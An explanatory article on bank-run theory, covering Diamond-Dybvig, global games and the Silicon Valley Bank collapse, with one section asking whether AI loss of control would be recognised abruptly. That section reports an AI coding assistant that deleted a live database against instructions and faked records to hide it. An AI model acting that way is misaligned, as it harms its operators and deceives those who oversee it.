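# Bank run theory and sudden panic, and whether AI loss of control would be recognised as abruptly

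## What is a bank run?

A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw their money at once because they expect the bank to fail or other depositors to withdraw. No ordinary bank keeps enough cash to pay all its depositors on the same day, so a run can close even a long-established bank within days. In the three years from 1930, the number of banks in the United States halved, in many cases because of runs, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022), a background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics. Two of the winners, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, published the model of runs that much later work builds on in 1983.

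Bank runs still happen. In March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, tried to withdraw about a quarter of their money in one day, and the state regulator closed the bank the next morning. Economists disagree about how often runs cause the failure of banks that would otherwise have survived. A small invented bank can illustrate most of the concepts needed to follow that debate.

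### An invented bank

People who borrow to buy a house need to know that the lender will not suddenly demand the money back, while people with savings want to be able to spend them tomorrow. A bank serves both groups by taking deposits that it must repay on demand and lending them out for years. Economists call this maturity transformation.

Suppose 1,000 people have each deposited $100,000 in a bank, and no government insures the deposits. The bank owes them $100 million, payable whenever they ask. Its owners have put in another $5 million. The bank keeps $10 million of the $105 million in cash and has lent the other $95 million as twenty-year mortgages.

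| $ million | Sound bank | Same bank after loan losses |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 10 |
| Loans | 95 | 88 |
| Total assets | 105 | 98 |
| Deposits | 100 | 100 |
| Owners' capital | 5 | −2 |

The last line, capital, is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes, not a store of cash. In *International Money and Banking*, a set of lecture notes from University College Dublin, Whelan (2025) complains that journalists and even the head of America's largest bank talk as if capital were cash that a bank had "set aside".

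One Monday, 150 depositors ask the sound bank for a total of $15 million, but it has only $10 million in cash, so it cannot pay the last fifty people in the queue. The bank is still solvent, because its assets are worth $5 million more than its debts, but it is illiquid, meaning it does not have enough cash to pay what it owes now.

The bank might borrow the missing $5 million from another bank or from the central bank. Otherwise it has to sell mortgages, and a quick sale brings a low price. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, defines an illiquid asset as one that fetches less today than its future payments are worth today. If buyers offer 80 cents on the dollar, the bank must sell $6.25 million of mortgages to raise $5 million. The owners' capital of $5 million can absorb the $1.25 million loss. But if 400 depositors turn up instead of 150, the bank must raise $30 million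 beyond its cash, which means selling $37.5 million of mortgages at a loss of $7.5 million, more than its capital. With these numbers, withdrawals alone make a solvent bank insolvent once more than 300 depositors come.

The bank in the right-hand column has no queue, but some borrowers have stopped paying and its mortgages are worth $88 million instead of $95 million. It owes $100 million and owns $98 million, so it is insolvent, meaning its assets are worth less than its debts. It still has $10 million in cash. On a normal day a few customers take money out and a few others pay money in, so the bank meets every request and could go on like this for a long time. In Whelan's starker example, a bank with €50 in cash, €100 in loans and €149 in deposits looks very safe to anyone who wants cash, but a 2 per cent fall in the value of its loans would make it insolvent.

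It is hard to tell from outside whether a bank is insolvent or only short of cash. Its published accounts rely on its own valuation of its loans, and Whelan notes that failing banks tend to overstate what their loans are worth. On 29 September 2008, Ireland's banks asked their government for help, saying they were fundamentally sound but temporarily short of cash. The government guaranteed almost all their debts. The banks turned out to be insolvent, and honouring the guarantee cost the state an enormous amount.

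### First come, first served

A bank pays withdrawals in full, in order of arrival, until it runs out of money. If all 1,000 depositors of the sound bank come at once, it has $10 million in cash and can raise another $76 million by selling every mortgage at 80 cents on the dollar. That is enough to repay the first 860 depositors in full, leaving nothing for the last 140.

A depositor who expects a crowd therefore has a strong reason to get there first. Someone who withdraws early loses a morning and some interest if the bank survives, but someone who waits could lose their whole deposit. The incentive to rush comes largely from the bank paying people in the order they arrive. If it instead paid each of the 1,000 people 86 cents on the dollar whenever they came, everyone would lose something in a collapse, but nobody would gain by arriving before a neighbour.

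This is also why a depositor who thinks the bank is sound may still run. Even if she is certain that every borrower will repay, she does better to leave if she expects more than 300 others to go, because the bank's hurried sales will then use up its capital. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* explains that depositors need only fear that the bank has too little capital to absorb the losses of a fire sale. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, said in a 2009 speech that a panic may be collectively irrational and yet "entirely rational at the individual level" (quoted in Chicago Booth Review, 2015).

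Deposit insurance removes this reason to run for anyone whose balance is under the limit, which in the United States is generally $250,000. At Silicon Valley Bank, more than 94 per cent of deposits by value were above that limit. Those depositors were in much the same position as the customers of the invented bank. As the CFA Institute puts it, the first in line would get everything back, and people who waited too long might not.

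### What depositors expect of each other

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. The invented bank has two equilibria, one in which everyone leaves their money in and one in which everyone takes it out. Driving on the right is also an equilibrium, because a driver who switches to the left alone gains nothing and risks a fatal crash. Driving on the left works just as well once everyone does it, but at the bank, the equilibrium in which everyone withdraws is much worse than the other. Diamond describes each of the bank's equilibria as a self-fulfilling prophecy about who will withdraw.

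Strategic complementarity, in which each person gains more from an action when more others take it, makes two equilibria possible at the bank. Panic buying of toilet paper is another example. A household with a full cupboard has no use for another twelve rolls unless it expects its neighbours to clear the shelves, and each shopper who leaves with a full trolley gives the next one more reason to stock up.

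A bank run depends on the bank's fundamentals as well as on depositors' expectations. Fundamentals are the bank's underlying strength, apart from what people believe about it. Frightened depositors can weaken a bank by forcing it to sell assets at a loss, so the fundamentals that determine the kind of run are those from before anyone ran. A run on the bank in the left-hand column is a panic run, meaning the bank would have survived if its depositors had expected each other to stay. In the right-hand column, the money was already missing, and a run only determines who bears the loss.

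The last of these ideas is common knowledge, which has a stricter meaning here than in everyday speech. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, every student in a class may have heard that the teacher will be late, and each may still believe that she is the only one who knows. When one of them says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the teacher, but the news becomes common knowledge. Harvard Gazette's *Why is your head not exploding?* (2025) reports the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that people constantly track whether a fact is common knowledge, mostly without being aware of it.

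A thousand depositors can each have private doubts about a bank and still keep their money there, because each supposes that the others are calm. A public event, even a false report, can prompt them to withdraw. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. Readers who know the story is wrong may withdraw anyway, because they expect less well-informed readers to believe it. He adds that a bank benefits from having a large lobby, because if the queue stretches into the street, passers-by may conclude that a run has begun.

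### Three dates

A bank's collapse involves three separate dates: when the bank becomes weak, when somebody knows it, and when everybody acts on it. People looking back tend to treat these as one because the third makes the news. At Silicon Valley Bank, they were many months apart.

The bank was weak because it had put much of its depositors' money into long-dated government and mortgage bonds while interest rates were low. The Federal Reserve then raised its rate from 0.25 per cent in March 2022 to 4.5 per cent in December, which reduced the value of older bonds that paid less. By the end of September 2022, the bonds the bank meant to hold to maturity were worth $15.9 billion less than it had paid, while its tangible capital was $11.8 billion, according to *The Demise of Silicon Valley Bank* in the newsletter Net Interest. At market prices, the bank was insolvent. But accounting rules let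 it value those bonds at cost, so the accounts it published on 24 February 2023 still showed $16 billion of capital, according to ICAEW's *Chart of the week*.

The second date is harder to fix, because different people knew different amounts. Supervisors found faults in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but issued no formal finding for most of that time, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its own review. In June 2022 the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff named the bank among those with the largest unrealised losses of this kind. In November examiners discussed lowering one of its ratings, but put off telling the bank until the new year. These details come from the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), which also found that the examiners had not grasped how much the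 losses mattered. According to the same review, officials considered removing the bank's chief executive from the board of the Federal Reserve's San Francisco branch as the ratings fell. They left him there, partly to avoid signalling to the market that his bank was in decline.

Outsiders had worked it out too. Fortune reported on the day the bank closed that a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, had been warning about it on Twitter for nearly two months. About two weeks before the run, the Financial Times described a $15 billion unrealised loss on the bank's bonds, in an article that Daring Fireball's *The Financial Times, Two Weeks Ago* (2023) later highlighted. Both warnings were public, but most depositors kept their money in the bank.

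The third date was 9 March 2023, when the losses behind the run were more than five months old. The evening before, the bank had announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2 billion in new capital. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion on the 9th, and requests for another $100 billion were waiting on the 10th.

Such long delays are common. Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, who studied more than 5,000 American failures, write in the Richmond Fed's *Bank Failures* (2026) that capital usually falls and losses mount for years before a bank fails. But not every case has all three dates, or has them in that order. A false rumour can set off a run on a bank that was never weak. In Dublin in 2008, the government acted before it knew what it was guaranteeing.

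### AI loss of control

The three dates can also differ for dangers other than failing banks, including the possible loss of human control over artificial intelligence. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The paper defines AI loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has strayed so far outside its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results.

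A 2025 incident shows why both parts of the definition matter. An AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the damage. It had plainly gone outside its limits, but people found out and contained the harm, so this was a warning sign rather than loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collect many such signs, most of them from experiments, and take no position on how high the risk is today.

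The institute's newsletter introduced an interview with the three authors by quoting a line from Ernest Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises* about how a man goes bankrupt: "Gradually, and then suddenly." The three expect control of AI to slip gradually. In the interview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili said that the most dangerous case would be a loss so gradual that nobody noticed until too late. Hemingway's line fits a failing bank because it covers two different things, losses that mount gradually and depositors who leave suddenly. Applied to AI, it could describe either the loss of control or recognition, and either could be sudden without the other. Recognition here means the point at which the public or officials come to treat the danger as real and in need of action.

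Timing matters more for AI loss of control than for a bank run. A government can still compensate depositors after a bank has closed, but AI loss of control might be recognised only after it is too late to prevent a catastrophe. The first question is therefore whether the public and governments would recognise it as abruptly as depositors abandon a bank, perhaps after years in which specialists had given warning and little had happened.

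The second question is whether such a sudden change of mind would help or hinder a coordinated response. At a bank, the sudden discovery that everyone else is worried causes the damage, because each depositor's best response is to withdraw their money first. With a danger that calls for joint action, the same discovery could finally persuade governments and companies to act together, or it could make them rush to protect themselves at each other's expense.

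## How can the same bank stay calm or collapse?

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, described a bank that can collapse even though it makes no bad loans. Its only investment is certain to pay off if the bank holds it long enough, so any run on the bank is a panic run. They also wanted to explain why people would use such a bank. Earlier theories had mostly taken banks for granted, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Financial Intermediation and the Economy* (2022). In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the promise that depositors can withdraw at any time makes deposits worth having but also exposes the bank to runs.

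### Why anyone would use the bank

The model has three dates, 0, 1 and 2. At date 0 each person has one dollar. (Diamond and Dybvig wrote of units of a single good, but dollars are easier to follow.) A long investment turns each dollar into R dollars at date 2, where R is more than 1. Anyone who stops the investment at date 1 gets only the original dollar back.

At date 0, nobody knows when they will need their money. At date 1, some people learn that they are impatient, meaning that they must spend now and have no use for money later. The rest are patient and can either leave their money invested until date 2 or take it out at date 1 and keep it at home. Everyone knows from the start the fraction t who will be impatient, but nobody can see which type another person is. Because an insurer cannot check whether a customer really needs cash at date 1, nobody can buy insurance against that need.

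A person who invests alone ends up with $1 if she is impatient and $R if she is patient. A cautious person would give up part of the R to have more than $1 in an emergency. Diamond and Dybvig assume that people are cautious enough to want this (in technical terms, their relative risk aversion is above 1). The best early payment c1 and late payment c2 then satisfy two equations:

U′(c1) = R·U′(c2)

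t·c1 + (1 − t)·c2/R = 1

U(c) is a person's satisfaction from c dollars, and U′(c) is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar. Paying out a dollar at date 1 costs R dollars at date 2, so the early payment should rise until an extra dollar at date 1 adds R times as much satisfaction as one at date 2. The other equation limits the payments to what the investments yield. In the solution, c1 is more than 1, and c2 is less than R but more than c1.

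Diamond's 2007 example has 100 people with $1 each. A quarter of them will be impatient, R is 2, and satisfaction is U(c) = 1 − 1/c. With that formula, the late payment should be √2 times the early one, and the budget then gives about $1.28 early or $1.81 late. Someone who invests alone can expect a satisfaction of 0.375, while a customer of a bank offering these terms can expect 0.391. The customer gets $1.68 on average, compared with $1.75 for the lone investor, so her insurance costs her seven cents.

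The bank can pay $1.28 on an investment worth $1 at date 1 because it expects few depositors to withdraw then. If only the 25 impatient depositors withdraw, the bank owes them $32 and cashes in 32 of its 100 investments. The other 68 grow to $136 by date 2, which gives each of the 75 patient depositors $1.813. That is more than $1.28, so a patient depositor who expects the other patient ones to wait will wait too.

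This arrangement works only if people cannot easily trade with each other, an objection that the economist Charles Jacklin raised in 1987. Suppose people could sell claims on date-2 money at date 1, at a price that matched the bank's terms. Someone who had invested alone could then keep her $2 if she turned out patient, or sell her claim for about $1.41 if she turned out impatient. Both amounts are more than the bank pays, so nobody would deposit. Diamond answered in 1997 that many savers have no access to such markets. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that only 24 per cent of American households owned shares in 1984.

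### When waiting stops paying

The bank doesn't guarantee the $1.813. Its depositors own it jointly, and those who wait share whatever is left, so the amount they get depends on how many people withdraw early.

Let f be the fraction of all depositors who withdraw at date 1, and r1 the amount the bank pays each of them. For every dollar deposited, the bank pays out f·r1 and has to stop that much of its investment. The remaining 1 − f·r1 grows R-fold by date 2, and the fraction 1 − f who waited divide it equally. Each of them therefore receives

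r2(f) = (1 − f·r1)R/(1 − f)

If 50 of the 100 depositors withdraw, the bank pays out $64 and has $36 still invested. That becomes $72, or $1.44 for each of the 50 who waited, so they get more than the $1.28 paid to each person who withdrew. If 60 withdraw, the bank pays out $76.80. The remaining $23.20 becomes $46.40, or $1.16 for each of the other 40, who would have done better to withdraw.

The tipping point is the value of f at which both choices pay the same. Setting r2(f) equal to r1 and solving for f gives

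f = (R − r1)/(r1(R − 1)) = 0.72/1.28 = 0.5625

| Depositors who withdraw at date 1 | Left for each who waits | Better choice for a patient depositor |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 | Wait |
| 50 | $1.44 | Wait |
| 56 | $1.29 | Wait |
| 57 | $1.26 | Withdraw |
| 60 | $1.16 | Withdraw |
| 75 | $0.32 | Withdraw |
| 79 or more | Nothing | Withdraw |

The 25 impatient depositors withdraw whatever happens, so waiting remains the better choice for the 75 patient depositors as long as no more than 31 of them withdraw too.

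Patient depositors have to decide before they know what the others will do, so each acts on a forecast. If they all expect 25 withdrawals, they all wait, and only 25 people withdraw. If they all expect everyone to withdraw, they all go to the bank, which can raise only $100. That pays 78 people in full and leaves 16 cents for the 79th. Anyone who had waited would have received nothing. In both cases the forecast comes true and no depositor could have done better by being the only one to act differently, so both outcomes are equilibria.

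When the patient depositors wait, the bank pays out $168 in all. In a run it pays out $100, because it has stopped every investment before any could grow. Depositors then get back their original dollar on average, but each risks getting nothing, so they would have been better off without the bank.

A small doubt does not bring the bank down. If a rumour leads every patient depositor to expect 27 withdrawals instead of 25, waiting would still pay $1.79, so they all wait, only 25 people withdraw, and the rumour proves wrong. A run is also hard to reverse. A depositor who expects 97 people to withdraw should withdraw too, even though she knows a few will stay. There is also a balance point when exactly 56.25 per cent of depositors withdraw, where patient depositors do equally well by waiting or withdrawing, but Diamond and Dybvig dismiss it as having no economic meaning.

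In 1983 Diamond and Dybvig called the good equilibrium "very fragile", but Diamond described it in a later article as locally stable. The two descriptions are compatible because a few people's private worries fade, while an event that changes dozens of forecasts at once can push the bank past the tipping point.

A bank could rule out runs by promising only $1 to those who withdraw early. It could then repay everybody at date 1, so patient depositors would have no reason to hurry. But people could get $1 by investing alone, so the bank would no longer be offering any insurance. *The Diamond-Dybvig Revolution* (Shell and Zhang, 2019) divides the possible promises into three ranges. With Diamond's numbers, a bank that promises up to $1 never has a run, and a bank that promises between $1 and $1.60 may or may not have one. Above $1.60, patient depositors always withdraw early, because waiting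 would pay less even if all the other patient depositors stayed.

Within the middle range, more generous insurance makes a run easier to start. A bank that promised $1.10 would reach the tipping point only when 82 per cent of depositors withdrew, while a bank that promised $1.50 would reach it at 33 per cent.

### What could set off a run

The model does not determine which forecast depositors will make. Diamond and Dybvig list a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a gloomy government forecast and even sunspots as possible triggers. Economists now use "sunspot" for any event that doesn't affect a bank's fundamentals but changes what people expect of each other. Such an event would cause a run if depositors believed it would. But it would have to be close to common knowledge, because at least 32 patient depositors have to change their minds together.

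One difficulty for the theory is that nobody would put money into a bank if they were sure of a run, so a run that everyone foresaw could never happen. Diamond and Dybvig reply that people will deposit at least some of their wealth if they think a run is possible but unlikely enough. They would not deposit all of it under the satisfaction formula in Diamond's example, because ending up with nothing is infinitely bad.

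*Equilibrium Bank Runs* (Peck and Shell, 2003) compares two contracts that a hypothetical bank could offer its two depositors. One serves them best if there is no run, and the other is slightly less generous but makes runs impossible. The more generous contract is worth the risk as long as the chance of a run is below about 0.88 per cent.

That figure is the most risk the depositors would accept, not a prediction of how often runs happen. The model does not determine the probability of a run, so Peck and Shell had to assume one, and Shell and Zhang likewise treat it as a belief that depositors hold. Even then, there may be more than one answer. In one of Shell and Zhang's examples, a cautious promise with a 0.53 per cent risk of a run and a more generous one with a 1.07 per cent risk serve depositors equally well.

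Many economists in the early 1980s would have seen the model's multiple equilibria as a flaw. In his Nobel lecture, Dybvig (2025) recalls being taught in an introductory course that a model with more than one equilibrium was not a real economic model, because "you can't do prediction". On his web page, he calls the multiple equilibria the interesting feature of the work.

He has a point, since a theory with only the calm outcome could not explain a panic run. But the model gives a supervisor little help in judging whether a particular bank will have a run next month, because it shows how many withdrawals would make waiting a mistake but not whether depositors will expect that many.

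### Runs that follow bad news

Depositors may also run because they have learned bad news about the bank. *A Model of Reserves, Bank Runs, and Deposit Insurance* (Bryant, 1980) had already based a case for bank deposits on incomplete information and the costs of illiquidity. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, some patient depositors in Bryant's model privately receive bad news about the bank's future and withdraw because of it. They do not have to guess what anyone else will do, and deposit insurance does not stop them.

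Bryant's model has no long investment, but Diamond's bank can still illustrate the difference. Suppose patient depositors learn at date 1 that each dollar invested will become only 90 cents at date 2, instead of $2. Even if only the 25 impatient depositors withdraw, the remaining $68 will shrink to $61.20, or 82 cents for each person who waits. Taking $1.28 at date 1 is better whatever the others do, so a run is now the only equilibrium. With these numbers, that happens whenever the expected payoff per dollar invested falls below about $1.41, even if the investment doesn't lose money.

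Diamond and Dybvig contrast their model with Bryant's, which they group with the account of Irving Fisher, an American economist. Fisher wrote in 1911 that depositors run to cut their losses once a bank's assets no longer cover its deposits, which fits a run on a bank that is already insolvent. Diamond and Dybvig's model describes a panic run, which starts with a change in expectations that "could depend on almost anything".

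The two kinds of run are less distinct than this suggests. Green and Lin (1996), in *Implementing Efficient Allocations in a Model of Financial Intermediation*, credit Bryant with finding the problem of several equilibria too, whereas the Academy sees no coordination problem in his model. The two causes can also combine. Chari and Jagannathan (1988), in *Banking Panics, Information, and Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, studied depositors who see a long queue and reasonably take it as a sign that the bank may be about to fail. Sometimes they are right, but a run can also start when nobody has bad news, because these depositors cannot tell whether the people in the queue are informed or just need cash.

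### Would a better contract prevent runs?

Diamond and Dybvig's run depends on the bank paying $1.28 to anyone who asks until it has nothing left. They pointed out that if a bank knows exactly 25 people will need cash, it can prevent a run by announcing that it will stop paying at some point between the 25th withdrawal and the 56th. Patient depositors can then be sure that they will do better by waiting, so they have no reason to run. An essay from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, concludes that the bank in the basic model is not inherently unstable. The remedy works less well when the bank cannot predict how many people will need cash, because it may turn away some who do.

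Green and Lin proposed a more flexible contract for that harder case. Every depositor tells the bank at date 1 whether she needs her money, and the more people say they do, the less each of them gets. Green and Lin show that patient depositors then do best to tell the truth, so the run disappears. They call Diamond and Dybvig's original arrangement "ill-defined or incomplete", because what a person receives depends only on her own claim. Their later article, *Diamond and Dybvig's Classic Theory of Financial Intermediation*, illustrates the result with three depositors whom the bank must serve one at a time.

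When the bank serves people in order, the proof works backwards from the end of the day. Depositors know the time, so they have a good idea of their place in the queue. If a patient depositor arrives in the last second, almost certainly nobody will come after her and drain the bank. Whatever remains will grow, so she leaves her money in. The patient depositor just before her can work this out and does the same, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier patient depositor, back to the start of the queue.

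Peck and Shell found that runs can return if depositors do not know their place in the queue. They also assumed that people who do not want to withdraw stay at home, since customers are unlikely to visit a bank just to say so. In their example, two depositors each put in 3 units, and the investment grows by only 5 per cent. The bank pays 3.148 to the first person who withdraws early and 2.852 to the second. A patient depositor who expects the other to withdraw would get 2.994 by waiting. If she joins the queue, she has an even chance of either payment, which averages 3, so she is slightly better off running.

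If the bank cut the first payment only slightly, from 3.1481 to 3.1463, the run would no longer be an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Bank Runs Revisited*, a 2011 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argues that Peck and Shell's contract is not the best available and that the run disappears under the best one. But Andolfatto and Nosal (2017), in *Bank panics in scale economies*, replaced the first-come, first-served rule with a fixed cost of investment and found that panics were still possible under a wide range of conditions.

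Theorists have not settled whether a panic run could still happen under the best contract a bank might write. But Peck and Shell say that such sophisticated contracts, both in their own work and in Green and Lin's, are "apparently not observed in practice". The original result still holds for ordinary accounts.

That still leaves the simple contract unexplained. An editor's note in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Quarterly Review* (2000) does not treat Green and Lin's result as a flaw in the model, and urges economists to study the legal and economic conditions that lead banks to offer simple deposits. Peck and Shell suggest that the models leave out the banker's temptations. For instance, a banker who may pay less whenever many customers claim to need cash could exaggerate how many had asked, and a depositor at the counter could not check.

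## What decides whether a run happens?

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a bank can either survive or suffer a run, and the model doesn't determine which happens. Economists studying currencies had the same problem. In the early 1990s speculators broke several European exchange-rate pegs that had been weak for at least two years, and then the Mexican peso's peg, which had been weak for perhaps one. Concerted selling at any time in those periods would have forced the authorities to abandon the pegs. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, asked why the attacks came when they did.

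They traced the difficulty to an assumption that theorists had made for convenience, that the strength of the currency (or the bank) is common knowledge. If each person instead has a slightly different private view of it, the two possible outcomes can be reduced to one. A coordination game in which each player sees the fundamentals with a slight private error is called a global game. The idea comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993).

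### Two investors

In the simplest example, two people decide separately whether to invest in a project. Anyone who stays out gets nothing. If both invest, each gets θ (theta), a number that measures how good the project is. Someone who invests alone gets θ − 1. *Global Games*, a survey of the field by Morris and Shin (2000), takes this example from van Damme and Carlsson.

When both players know θ exactly, the outcome depends on its value. If θ is above 1, investing is profitable even for a player who invests alone. If θ is below 0, investing loses money even if the other player also invests. If θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, as at the bank, one in which both invest and one in which neither does.

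Now suppose each of them has only a private estimate of θ, which may be slightly too high or too low. If one of them has an estimate below 0, she stays out whatever she thinks her partner will do. If her estimate is 0.01, she would invest if she were sure that he would too. But his estimate is about as likely to be lower than hers as higher, so there is nearly an even chance that it is below 0 and that he will stay out. Investing would lose her almost half a unit on average, so she stays out too. He can work this out, which makes him wary of investing when his own estimate is slightly higher than 0.01, and the same reasoning then makes her wary at estimates higher still.

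The same reasoning works downwards from 1. If her estimate is 0.99, she thinks there is nearly an even chance that his is above 1, in which case he will certainly invest. That chance is enough to make investing worthwhile for her.

Both lines of reasoning lead to a cutoff of one half. Someone whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks her partner's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so she expects investing to pay her estimate minus one half, which is zero when the estimate is one half. The only equilibrium left is to invest above one half and stay out below it, however small the errors in the estimates are. This is a bad result for the two investors, who would gain from investing together at any θ above 0.

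Talking to each other might help, but Morris and Shin's survey describes a case in which it cannot fully solve the problem. If each player gains when the other invests, whether or not she invests herself, she has a reason to encourage him to invest even when she plans not to, so he cannot rely on what she tells him. Depositors are in a similar position, since someone about to withdraw would like everyone else to leave their money in the bank.

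### The threshold in a crowd

A regime change game extends this reasoning to a crowd. A status quo, such as a bank, a currency peg or a dictatorship, falls once enough people act against it. The version below follows *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) but uses a simpler kind of error.

Let θ now stand for the strength of the status quo, measured as the share of people who must act to bring it down. Someone who acts gives up c, a number between 0 and 1, and receives 1 if the status quo falls. They therefore gain 1 − c if it falls and lose c if it survives, while someone who does nothing gets zero. Acting is worthwhile if the chance of a collapse is at least c.

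The status quo falls even if nobody acts when its strength is 0 or less, and survives even if everybody acts when its strength is above 1. For strengths in between, there would again be two equilibria if everyone knew the strength and knew that everyone else knew it.

Instead, each person receives a private signal x, which differs from θ by at most e in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Before seeing their signals, people consider all values of θ equally likely, which economists call a flat prior. Suppose everyone acts when their signal is below some cutoff x\*, and the status quo then falls whenever θ is at most θ\*. Two conditions determine x\* and θ\*.

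At the threshold strength, the share of people with signals below the cutoff must be just enough to bring the status quo down:

(x\* − θ\* + e)/2e = θ\*

A person whose signal is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, which means that she puts the chance of a collapse at exactly c:

(θ\* − x\* + e)/2e = c

The left-hand sides add up to 1, whatever e is. The right-hand sides must therefore add up to 1 as well, which gives

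θ\* = 1 − c

The second condition then gives the cutoff for signals, x\* = θ\* + e(1 − 2c).

You can also see this without algebra. A person at the cutoff has no idea whether most people's signals are higher or lower than hers. As far as she can tell, the share of people who will act is equally likely to be anything from none to all. The chance that it reaches 60 per cent, for example, is 40 per cent. She is indifferent when the chance of reaching θ\* equals c, so θ\* must be 1 − c.

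The cost of acting therefore decides how strong a status quo must be to survive. A bank depositor loses little by withdrawing needlessly compared with what she loses by staying too long. If the first costs her $1 and the second $9, she should leave once she thinks the chance of failure is 10 per cent. With c at 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, so the run succeeds even at a bank that would fail only if 90 per cent of its depositors withdrew.

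### A small slide and a large collapse

If c is 0.4 and signals are wrong by at most 0.02, the threshold is 0.6, and people act on signals below 0.604.

| Strength (share needed to bring it down) | Share who act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | None | Survives |
| 0.63 | None | Survives |
| 0.62 | 10% | Survives |
| 0.61 | 35% | Survives |
| 0.60 | 60% | Falls |
| 0.59 | 85% | Falls |
| 0.58 | Everyone | Falls |

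Nobody acts when the status quo's strength is 0.624 or more, because even the lowest signal is then at or above the cutoff. At 0.584 or less, practically everyone acts. The strength can therefore fall from 0.95 to 0.63 without anyone acting, and then a fall one-eighth as large, from 0.624 to 0.584, brings in practically everyone. If the errors were smaller, an even smaller fall would have the same effect. Angeletos and colleagues show that, in the limit as the errors shrink to zero, the share who act jumps from none to all as the strength falls past 1 − c.

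No other outcome is possible, because reasoning from either extreme leads to the same threshold. A person with a signal below 0.004 puts the chance that the status quo's strength is 0 or less at more than 40 per cent, so she acts whatever she expects others to do. Everyone can work out that people with such signals will act, and that their actions would bring down a status quo slightly stronger than 0. Anyone with a signal below 0.027 should therefore act too. Repeating this reasoning raises the threshold to 0.049 and then towards 0.604. At the other extreme, nobody acts on a signal above 1.004. Once everyone knows that, nobody acts on a signal above 0.989, and repeating the reasoning lowers this threshold towards 0.604 too.

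Somebody with a signal of 0.51 knows that the status quo would survive if nobody acted, because its strength is at least 0.49. She also knows that everyone else knows this, since no other signal can be more than 0.04 below hers. But each further layer of "everyone knows that everyone knows" requires a signal 0.04 higher than the last. Her signal is high enough for thirteen layers, but the fourteenth would need 0.54. It is therefore never common knowledge that the status quo could survive, and in this game that is enough to make her act. Morris and Shin call this a "grain of doubt", and argue that it can cause a crisis even when everyone knows that the fundamentals are sound.

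Hardly anyone reasons through thirteen layers of belief, and in the example it takes about a hundred rounds of elimination to bring the lower figure within 0.01 of the cutoff. Morris and Shin reply in their survey that people can reach the same decision much more simply. They estimate the strength from their own signal, assume that every level of participation is equally likely, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. In the example, someone with a signal of 0.51 who does this puts the chance of a collapse at about 49 per cent, which is above 40 per cent, so she acts.

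The game also suggests why a vulnerable currency peg can survive for years before it falls. Morris and Shin call a peg "ripe for attack" if it would survive when left alone but fall if all the speculators sold the currency. If everyone knew the fundamentals exactly, an attack could come whenever the peg was ripe. With private signals, speculators attack only when the fundamentals are in the weaker part of the ripe range. A peg could thus be ripe for two years and then fall when its fundamentals slipped a little further.

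Their 1998 article gave the wrong formula for the point at which this happens, and their survey corrects it. The corrected formula has the same form as 1 − c, where c is the cost of an attack divided by the fall in the exchange rate. If speculators would make 10 cents on the dollar from a devaluation and pay 1 cent to trade, the peg falls whenever it would take 90 per cent of them or fewer to break it. A tax that doubled the cost of trading would lower that figure to 80 per cent.

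### Back to the bank

In *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) applied the method to Diamond and Dybvig's bank. In their version, the long investment may fail and pay nothing. Its chance of success depends on the fundamentals, and each depositor gets a private signal about the fundamentals before deciding whether to withdraw.

The earlier proof does not apply directly to banks, because it requires each person's incentive to act to grow, or at least not shrink, as more people act. At a bank, that holds only until the money runs out. Diamond's bank, which promised $1.28 to each of its 100 depositors, runs out after 78 withdrawals. Until then, each withdrawal leaves less for those who wait. After that, those who wait get nothing, and each extra person in the queue lowers the others' chances of being paid. The advantage of running therefore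 falls from about $1.28 when 78 people withdraw to an average of $1 when all 100 do.

Goldstein and Pauzner call this one-sided strategic complementarity. Running remains the better choice in a crowd of 100, so as withdrawals rise, the better choice switches from waiting to running only once. They used this to prove that only one cutoff can be an equilibrium, and then that every equilibrium has a cutoff. Their proof assumes that all errors within a fixed range are equally likely. Morris and Shin wrote in their survey that they did not know whether the whole result would hold for other kinds of error.

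The proof also needs extreme cases at both ends. At the bad end, nobody would wait for an investment that was almost sure to fail. At the good end, Goldstein and Pauzner assume that when the fundamentals are excellent, the investment pays its full return early, so the bank can repay everyone. Alternatively, a large investor might buy a bank that was certain to do well. They concede that this second explanation is less plausible if the "bank" stands for the whole world economy, because nobody outside it would be left to buy it.

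### When a run is unavoidable, a panic or absent

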